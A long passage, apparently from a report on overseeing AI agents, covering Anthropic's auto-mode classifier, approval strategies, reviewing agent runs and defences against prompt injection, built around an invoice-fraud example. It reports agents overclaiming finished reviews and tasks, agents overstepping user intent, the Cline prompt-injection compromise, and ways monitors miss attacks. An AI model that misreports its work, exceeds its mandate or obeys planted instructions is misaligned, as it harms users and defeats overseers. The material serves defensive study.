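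According to Anthropic, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and decides again only if the first answer is to block. It compares the action with a list of things to block, such as destroying data, sending secrets outside the firm or switching off security logs. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised that specific action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, because the agent chose the batch.

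The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

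#### What the classifier is shown

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code first removes the agent's explanations and the tool results from the transcript, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action by claiming, say, that the user has already agreed, and instructions planted in an email or web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check screens tool results for such instructions before the agent reads them. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier was worse at catching agents that had overstepped.

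This protection has a drawback in the invoice case. The classifier would receive the manager's request to pay the month's invoices and a tool call with a supplier, an amount and an account number. It would not receive the fraudulent email, so the email couldn't mislead it. But it also couldn't tell that the account number came from that email, and the payment would look like the other 59.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier blocks actions that would break the limit until the user lifts it. But the classifier has to find the limit in the transcript each time, and compaction can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule in the settings.

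#### What outside testing found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to see which ones auto mode missed. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the results on the withheld set are better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Apollo also designed the attacks to be hard, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

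In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study independent of Anthropic, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate much higher than 17%. One reason was that file edits inside the project can do harm but never reach the classifier.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested harm that doesn't show in the text of a command. They ran 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run would secretly delete or overwrite a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A model reads a short report of what the command changed, and Caper keeps or undoes the changes. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, which shows how much an approver gains from knowing a command's effects.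 Both the agent and the approving model came from companies other than Anthropic, so these figures are weak evidence of how often Anthropic's own models would fail.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as a message or a payment, so it has to cut off outbound network access during the trial run. A malicious program might also detect the trial and delay its harmful actions until the trial is over.

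### Choosing what a person approves

A supervisor can approve a plan instead of each action, approve only the actions that are hard to undo, or set limits before the run and restrict what the agent can reach. Each option requires fewer decisions than approving every action, but they leave different gaps in oversight.

**Approving a plan.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it. This works well for misunderstandings of the task, the errors that developers most often interrupt agents for, because they are usually visible in the plan and easy to correct there. It works less well for problems the agent meets later. For example, the manager could reasonably approve a plan to "match each invoice to an order and pay it" before the agent has opened the fraudulent email. The manager could ask the agent to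 state in the plan where it will get account numbers, and object if it would take them from emails. But approval doesn't force the agent to follow the plan, so something else still has to check its actions.

**Approving only irreversible actions.** If the agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, people see fewer prompts and spend more time on each, and a larger share of the prompts deserve attention. Many developers already work this way. Of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Nearly all the respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, but if an agent reads a password and then sends it somewhere, nobody can undo that. Agents also pick up planted instructions by reading. In the invoice example, all 60 payments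 are irreversible, so this rule alone would still leave the manager with 60 prompts. Asking only about accounts that the firm hasn't paid before would leave two or three, including one for the packaging supplier.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those who saw only the actions a model had picked out blocked 53.9%. People who set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action.

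Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, so the rules themselves weren't the main problem. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them during the run. A firm can avoid this by making some of its rules final, such as "never pay an account that isn't on the register" instead of "ask me about payments". Final rules are less convenient, since somebody has to update the register before the firm can pay a new supplier.

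**Using a sandbox.** A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The agent can work inside it with few approval prompts because a mistake can't spread far. Willison prefers sandboxes to auto mode. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" with a program that steals data. If the sandbox contains no private data, that program has nothing to steal. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, and Anthropic notes that tasks that need a network connection break the isolation. The invoice agent needs access to the mailbox and the bank, so a sandbox could stop it from sending the firm's files elsewhere but not from paying the wrong account.

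These methods work well together. The firm could restrict the agent to the mailbox and the payment system, have the payment system reject unregistered accounts, and ask the manager to approve each addition to the register. The manager would make a few decisions a month, each about something that could cause real loss.

### Keeping people on high-stakes actions

The 1,053 testers in the experiment added almost nothing to the classifier, but they were answering routine prompts in a stream, about code that wasn't theirs. The result therefore may not justify removing human reviewers altogether. If we assume that a more attentive reviewer would catch half of the classifier's 116 misses, the combined catch rate would rise from 89% to 94.5%. Even a smaller improvement may be worth several minutes of an engineer's time where a single miss could destroy a customer database.

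To get that improvement, the person has to review actions that the classifier has allowed. Reviewing only blocked actions can correct false alarms but can't catch harmful actions the classifier missed. The firm therefore has to choose actions for review by the damage they could do, regardless of the classifier's decision. Claude Code supports this through "ask" rules, which force a prompt for a chosen command even in auto mode.

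Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Some of Anthropic's customers do so. In interviews for *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto described leaving auto mode and checking each tool call by hand when working on such systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, and their accounts are not evidence that the manual checks catch anything, but they show where people who like auto mode still don't want to rely on it.

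A person can also use information from outside the transcript. When the agent requests approval to add the packaging supplier's new account to the register, the finance manager can phone the supplier, using the number on an old contract rather than the one in the email. With two or three such requests a month, the manager has time to call.

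## Checking finished work and reading the record of a run

Many supervisors let an agent finish and then check the result. They can take more time than someone answering a stream of permission prompts, and they can compare one part of the result with another. But without prompts, they have to work out for themselves where to look, and faulty work often looks as finished as good work.

### An experiment with hidden faults

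*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find faults of this kind. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. They could submit the code only after it passed automatic checks. The researchers warned them beforehand that these checks covered only basic functionality.

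In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a *silent defect*, which the checks didn't catch, and in the last two it had a fault that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds. The faulty version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would show it at once, because the balance should be zero. The 71 attempts ended as follows:

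| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
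| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, although most of these participants tried to check. One had the agent write tests and ran them without working out which risks the tests covered. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

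Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the failures. Across the six tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is the checking that an observer can see, such as running tests or reopening the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the fault. A manager's signature on a list of payments is evidence of perceived oversight, and a log of the documents the manager opened is evidence of behavioural oversight, but neither is evidence of effective oversight.

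The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judged its reviewers' diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily mistake the successful reviews for the less careful ones.

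Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

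The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the fault more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and at least one participant began to suspect a trap. Still, telling reviewers which faults they missed takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

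These were short laboratory tasks with planted faults, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes were low. The 39% also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. How the checks failed is more useful to a supervisor than the rate, because someone reviewing payments can just as easily do many checks that would never reveal a wrong account number.

### What developers read and what they skip

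The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rely on some of the same weak checks in their daily work. After a run, they typically open a comparison of the old and new code, start with the most important files and look for changes that seem out of place. They read test results and the agent's closing summary. Some ask the agent for a diagram of how data moves through the new code. Most skip the agent's visible reasoning, and one developer looks at only the plan and the final result.

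Developers review code more closely when the stakes are higher. One reads and approves every line of code that other teams depend on, while another is happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. An agent asked to fix one problem may also change code elsewhere, so the developer has to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four rules of thumb. Developers treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, expect a quick skim to reveal any problems, and trust the agent when the subject is new to them. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can check, which is fair, but some of the rules are riskier than others.

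Relying on tests can work well if a person has checked that the tests cover what matters. One developer would treat the code as a black box, provided people took full responsibility for the tests. The experiment with silent defects shows what happens when people don't take that responsibility. Skimming the code can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but it would probably not reveal that the code ignores refunds. A plan is even weaker evidence, since it describes only what the agent was going to do.

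The fourth rule is the most worrying, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a fault. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gives the same request to two agents and trusts the answer more if they agree. Agreement gives some protection against random slips, but not against weaknesses the two agents share.

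The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews record what the developers say they do, but they don't measure how many faults get through.

### Better displays of a run

Software can make a transcript easier to review by showing it differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of twelve people each, all using the web-browsing agent that placed the food order with the missing item. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. Many found the agent's log long and repetitive.

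For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* showed the main actions as linked boxes. The *citation* display explained the answer in a paragraph whose phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with ticks for those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct:

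| Display | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still choose the wrong date in one of them, and a flowchart shows the steps but not the date.

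The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages and screenshots. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new display. Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the small improvement came entirely from recognizing more of the correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

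The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers copied the agent's account into the new display even where it was false, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A tool that builds its summary from the agent's account could easily show the same false ticks.

Participants wanted an overview that they could expand for details. They also wanted to see which sources the agent had used, which alternatives it had passed over, and what it had searched for but not found. Some wanted to correct an assumption and have the agent redo the work. Several said they would still need a search engine, because the display could help them check individual facts but not whether the agent had missed something. No display of the run can fully show what the agent missed, because the agent may never have come across it.

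### The agent's own summary

An agent's closing summary is the easiest thing to read after a run, but it is poor evidence of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models folders of files to review, for example to check a billing service for security problems. All the files fitted in the models' contexts. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, then compared each report with the agent's tool calls and their results.

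In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In their reports on these incomplete reviews, agents claimed a complete review 53% of the time, left out the gap 28% of the time and admitted it only 20% of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

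The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates won't apply to every job. The models included Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, and newer models may do better. But within the two model families they compared, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Having the agent use sub-agents led it to open more files, but when it still didn't finish a review, most of its reports were misleading.

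Agents also claim to have finished tasks that they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims on AppWorld, a test built around personal apps, with the contents of the apps' databases. False claims of success made up 76% of failures among agents that explicitly announced completion.

The damage can spread to records that look independent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a flight booking as complete without verifying it, then added both flights to the user's real calendar with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Someone who checked the calendar would find the flights only because the agent had added them.

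#### Summaries with links to their sources

A summary is much more useful if each statement links to its source. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, first examined 96 runs of web agents and found that only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool finds the web pages that support an answer and opens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms still applied. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the town in the search box and correct it.

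Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with this tool and half with an ordinary list of source links. Among answers they judged correctly, the tool cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. They judged 46 of 56 answers correctly with the tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference too small to show that the tool improves accuracy. In a separate test, the tool missed about 14% of the relevant pages, so a reviewer can't assume that an unlinked page didn't matter.

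The linked passage has to be long enough to settle the question. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study of eight people checking AI answers about documents. In one example, a passage from a police report named an officer under "use of force details" but didn't make clear whether the officer had used force. Without adequate passages, participants often went back to searching the document for keywords.

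In the invoice case, a link from the €4,200 payment to its source would take the finance manager straight to the email with the new bank details. That would be an improvement on the list of 60 rows, but the link can't show whether the email is genuine or help the manager find an invoice that the agent overlooked.

### Finding the faulty step

Researchers who build tests for agents often pay people to mark the errors in transcripts, and their records give some idea of how long this takes. For *TRAIL* (2025), experts needed 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in one run, and nearly two hours with several rounds of verification. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people spent a combined 84 hours looking for the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Those runs averaged only 22 steps, and the annotators were still unsure about 15% to 30%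 of their labels.

Longer runs are often too much to read in full. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs averaged 65,000 tokens, which would take an average reader about three and a half hours to read. The researchers called unguided reading "prohibitively slow" and had an AI model suggest where to look. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers with similar suggestions took 8 to 12 minutes per run. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewers took 20 to 30 minutes even after an AI model had flagged possible errors.

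Experts also disagree about which step was at fault. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the step that introduced the decisive error in failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step in 40% of comparisons. Their choices were no more than five steps apart in 50% of comparisons and more than 20 steps apart in 38%.

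Annotators agree more on shorter runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their annotators scored 0.91 on customer-service and similar runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. The difficulty of code may explain some of that drop. On other sets of runs, *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 0.64 on a similar scale among people experienced in building agent systems.

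One reason for the disagreement is that a failed run usually contains many mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 per run in a sample of 50 failed runs. Only one mistake in each run was decisive, and the agent later repaired 62% of the others. The decisive mistake can also be far from the end of the run. In the LongRCA runs, the median distance was 48 steps. In one of those runs, a travel-planning agent used the price of one night as the cost of two. It later checked the budget and corrected a different sum but not this one, so a reader who started near the end would see the agent fixing its arithmetic.

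An error may not always have one correct location. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that *TRAIL*'s experts sometimes marked the error in a tool's output and sometimes in the model's own step, even for related problems.

AI suggestions can make agreement between human reviewers look better than it is. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people checked every label in a draft written by an AI model, and their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94. Since both started from the same draft, they may have accepted the same mistakes, and automation bias would make that more likely.

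People agree much more about whether a run succeeded than about which step was at fault. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators with written criteria gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. This is a good reason to judge the outcome first and look for the faulty step only if something is wrong. A firm that needs to know which step was at fault, for example before blaming a model or a supplier, therefore shouldn't rely on a single reader.

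These times and scores don't apply directly to a supervisor. The annotators in most of these studies knew that the run had failed, which makes the search easier. They also had to classify errors and justify their labels, which a supervisor can often skip.

### A procedure for checking a finished run

The ways in which reviewers fail suggest checking in this order:

1. Before the run, write down what evidence would show that it had failed, and plan a check that would produce that evidence.
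2. After the run, compare the outcome with a source that the agent neither wrote nor relied on.
3. Read the transcript around the steps with serious consequences and around anything that the comparison turned up.

The first step addresses the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment. For each check, the supervisor can ask what result to expect if the work were wrong. If the result would be the same, the check can't detect that fault. Asking this before reading anything the agent has written helps, because people can stop looking for faults once the agent's process seems reasonable. One participant in the display studies complained that an agent's citations made it hard to think of any path except the agent's own.

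In the second step, the source has to be independent of the fault being checked for. If an agent misunderstood a requirement and also wrote the tests, the tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake. The calendar entries for the unverified flights aren't independent either, but the airline's own booking page would be.

For the third step, the annotators of *CodeTracer* used a method that works well outside programming. They started from the failed result, found the step that had produced it, and asked which earlier decision had led to that step. They kept working backward until they reached a decision with no error before it. This lets a reader skip most of the transcript and still find a mistake made long before the end.

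Some work can't be checked against an independent record. If an agent summarises a long dispute, the manager can pick the few statements that would change a decision, open the letters they are based on and read the surrounding paragraphs. The manager can also search the file for letters that the summary doesn't mention. This is slower and less certain than comparing account numbers, and for an important dispute it may be better to read the whole file.

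None of these studies tested the three steps together. The case for them is that each addresses a failure that researchers have observed and takes a small fraction of the effort of reading everything.

### The procedure applied to 60 payments

Before the agent opens the mailbox, the finance manager could write down something like this:

| What might go wrong | What would show it | Where to look |
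|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong account | An account number the firm hasn't used for that supplier | The supplier register or old bank statements |
| The firm pays for goods that never arrived | A payment with no matching delivery | Warehouse records |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Two payments for the same invoice | The bank's record for this month and earlier ones |
| The agent misses an invoice | An unpaid balance | Statements requested directly from suppliers |
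| The agent's list is wrong | A row that differs from the actual payment | The bank's record |

The last column includes neither the mailbox nor the agent's summary. The fraudulent payment would pass the natural check of matching payments to emails, because the email and the payment contain the same account number.

The manager can make most of these comparisons in minutes with a spreadsheet. Suppose that three of the 60 account numbers aren't on the register. The manager searches the transcript for each number and reads from its first appearance to the payment. For the €4,200 payment, the search leads to the packaging supplier's email announcing a new bank. The manager might also find an older invoice with the previous account number, and no step in which the agent confirmed the change with anyone. At ten minutes each, the three cases take half an hour, plus three phone calls to the suppliers,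 compared with 52 hours to read the mailbox.

The search may find nothing if the account number was in a scanned attachment or if a sub-agent read the email. If the record doesn't show where the number came from, that is a reason to stop the payment until someone has confirmed the number.

To catch the fraud before any money is sent, the firm could have the agent prepare all 60 payments as a batch, which the bank releases once the manager has finished checking. The manager then reviews the finished work as a whole and can still stop any payment.

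Supplier statements are the best evidence of missed invoices. The manager can also search the mailbox for the word "invoice" and compare the results with the messages the agent opened, according to its tool calls. This check doesn't depend on whether the agent claims to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues compared files with tool calls in much the same way.

These checks cover only payments, and the agent may have done other things with its access, so the manager should also use software to extract from the tool calls a list of every message the agent sent, every file it deleted and every setting it changed. An agent whose only job was to pay invoices had no obvious reason to email anyone, so the manager should read any message it sent.

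## Detecting instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

Comparing account numbers with the register catches the €4,200 payment without anyone reading the mailbox. But someone has to find the email that led to the payment to learn whether a fraudster steered the agent.

Compromise is the hardest cause for a person to find, because the fault lies in what the agent read. The planted request may be a single 20-token sentence in a mailbox of a million tokens. A manager reading the emails in order would take 26 hours on average to reach it, and would then have to distinguish it from suppliers' genuine requests. Checking the agent's steps helps little, because the same steps would be right if the email were genuine.

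### From the email to the payment

Suppose the invoice agent also keeps notes for later runs. A reviewer could look for the false bank details at any of these points:

| Point | What happens | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | It joins 2,000 others in the mailbox | A message much like any supplier's notice of new bank details |
| The agent opens it | The full text enters the context | A routine tool call, and the text only if the reviewer opens the result |
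| The agent reads hundreds more emails | The text stays in the context, or compaction shortens it to a line about a new account | More routine tool calls |
| The agent pays | It copies the account number into a payment | A supplier, an amount and an account number |
| The agent saves its notes | It records the new account for next time | A short factual note that may not mention the email |
| The agent pays next month's invoice | It takes the account number from its notes | A transcript in which the email may not appear at all |

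By the second month, a reviewer could read every word of the run and still not find the cause.

The email contains a false claim, that the supplier has changed banks, and an instruction, to pay all later invoices into the new account. The false claim alone is enough to misdirect the €4,200. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, which uses planted instructions, from *knowledge corruption*, which can also use false information. A filter that looks for instructions will miss a plain false statement, so some defences work much better against one attack than the other.

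### The Cline incident

Cline is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing credential to release an unauthorised version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026. The only change was an added line that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Cline had published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m., almost eight hours later.

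The attacker had obtained the credential through prompt injection. Cline's project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) recounts how the attacker put instructions in the title of a report and the agent carried them out. Programmers downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The harm was slight, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no malicious code in the release.

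People noticed the release, not the planted title. The security company Endor Labs also detected the release, and its *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* credits the researcher Adnan Khan with reporting it first. Khan had also discovered the weakness in the sorting agent, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates his warning to Cline to 1 January, 47 days before the bad release. Cline had since removed the agent but not revoked the credential, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*.

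The eight hours are therefore the time it took to correct a public and fairly obvious consequence. If the attacker had kept the credential and published nothing, Khan would have had no release to report. Removing the agent also did nothing about what it had already given away, so a firm that finds a compromised agent has to check everything the agent could reach.

### Scanning what comes in

A scanner checks each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's scanner finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context and passes the material on. This lets the agent continue after a false alarm, but it also means the agent still reads any instructions that really were planted.

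False alarms are a particular problem in business mail, because almost every message asks somebody to do something. "Please pay by Friday" is an instruction, but usually a harmless one. If a scanner flagged 1% of harmless emails, the manager would have a manageable 20 to check in the mailbox. But the scanner might still miss the fraudulent email, since it contains only what a supplier might write to a human clerk.

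Detectors can also be less accurate on long documents. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested a detector called DataSentinel on documents averaging about 11,000 words, and it flagged every harmless document as an attack. They then used their own tool to find the three passages that had most influenced the model's answer, and gave the detector only those. False alarms fell to 6%, while the detector missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type. A second detector, AttentionTracker, missed 64% of the simplest attacks when given the full documents and 21% when given the shorter input.

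Tracing works only after the model has produced an answer. Before that, a firm can scan each email separately to keep the input short, but it may then miss an instruction split across emails.

### Checking actions against the request

Checking an agent's actions can catch an attack even if nobody recognises the planted text. Auto mode's classifier, for example, compares a tool call with what the user asked for. *AttriGuard* (2026) bases the test on what caused the action. Without an attack, the user's request is the main cause of each action, and emails and web pages supply evidence and details. An action is suspect if it depends on untrusted material more than the request justifies. *AttriGuard* warns against only asking whether an action looks plausible, because an attacker can easily supply a plausible reason.

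A user's request rarely spells out every step, so the check has to work out what the request permits. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each tool call with the request on three points: the kind of action, its target, and any conditions, such as an amount or a required confirmation. If a user asks an agent to summarise a payroll file and send only the summary to an auditor, the agent may find and read the file, because it can't write the summary otherwise. It isn't allowed to send the file itself, or to send the summary to anyone else.

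This method wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) in runs without an attack. At that rate, it would raise about ten false alarms a month if each of the 60 invoice payments took five steps. The researchers had already excluded 25 other flagged steps in which the agent had departed from the request with no attacker involved, so a flag does not prove that an agent was compromised.

Yao and colleagues also consider a request to "pay the bill in bill.txt". The file may supply the payee and the amount, but it can't give the agent new tasks. By the same reasoning, if an email told the invoice agent to forward the firm's contracts, the check would stop it. The check would probably allow the €4,200 payment, because the manager asked the agent to pay invoices, and invoices normally supply account numbers. The manager can prevent this by asking the agent to pay only accounts on the register,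 which gives the check a condition to apply.

### The Trajectory Labs trial

Auto mode combines a scanner with a check on actions. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried to get past both. It prepared 72 scenarios in which material that an agent read contained planted instructions, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Anthropic reports these results:

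| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models at the time | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's automated check | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it. The trial is better evidence that the models themselves have become hard to hijack with attacks of this kind. OpenAI's automated check had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate by about two-thirds.

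Anthropic commissioned the trial, but Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, whereas a determined attacker would practise on the model they meant to hijack. The trial also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have released newer models since.

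Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario have a lot in common. If we count only the 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of similar new ones might work. An attacker who finds a scenario that works can send it to thousands of mailboxes.

Evidence of a successful attack appeared within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run code hidden in a downloaded archive. Rehberger reports that the attack succeeds 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. The 80% applies to one attack that an expert built to defeat this system, so it doesn't contradict the trial's result of zero. But a firm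 shouldn't take the trial as a reason to let an agent pay whatever account an email names.

### Labelling data by where it came from

Scanners and action checks both depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. *Information-flow control* uses fixed rules instead. Software labels each piece of data by its origin, carries the label along when the agent copies or combines data, and blocks certain actions if the label doesn't permit them. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

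CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, apply this idea to agents. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoices, the program might go through the firm's orders, find the invoice for each, look up the supplier's account in the register and pay it. Emails can supply values to the program but can't add steps. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from. If a rule requires account numbers to come from the register, CaMeL refuses to pay an account whose number came from an email. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will end up.

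FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes, which suits tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out its rules, which would work like this for the invoices:

1. The firm labels the manager's request, its own order records and the supplier register as trusted, and all incoming email as untrusted.
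2. When the agent opens an email, FIDES stores the text separately and puts only a placeholder in the context of the model that plans the work.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the stored text and answers questions about it. Its answers are untrusted too, but the firm can limit them to yes or no, or to one name from the list of registered suppliers. Such an answer has no room for a planted instruction, so the firm may let the planning model act on it.
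4. Before each payment, a program checks the labels and refuses to pay unless the account number is trusted.

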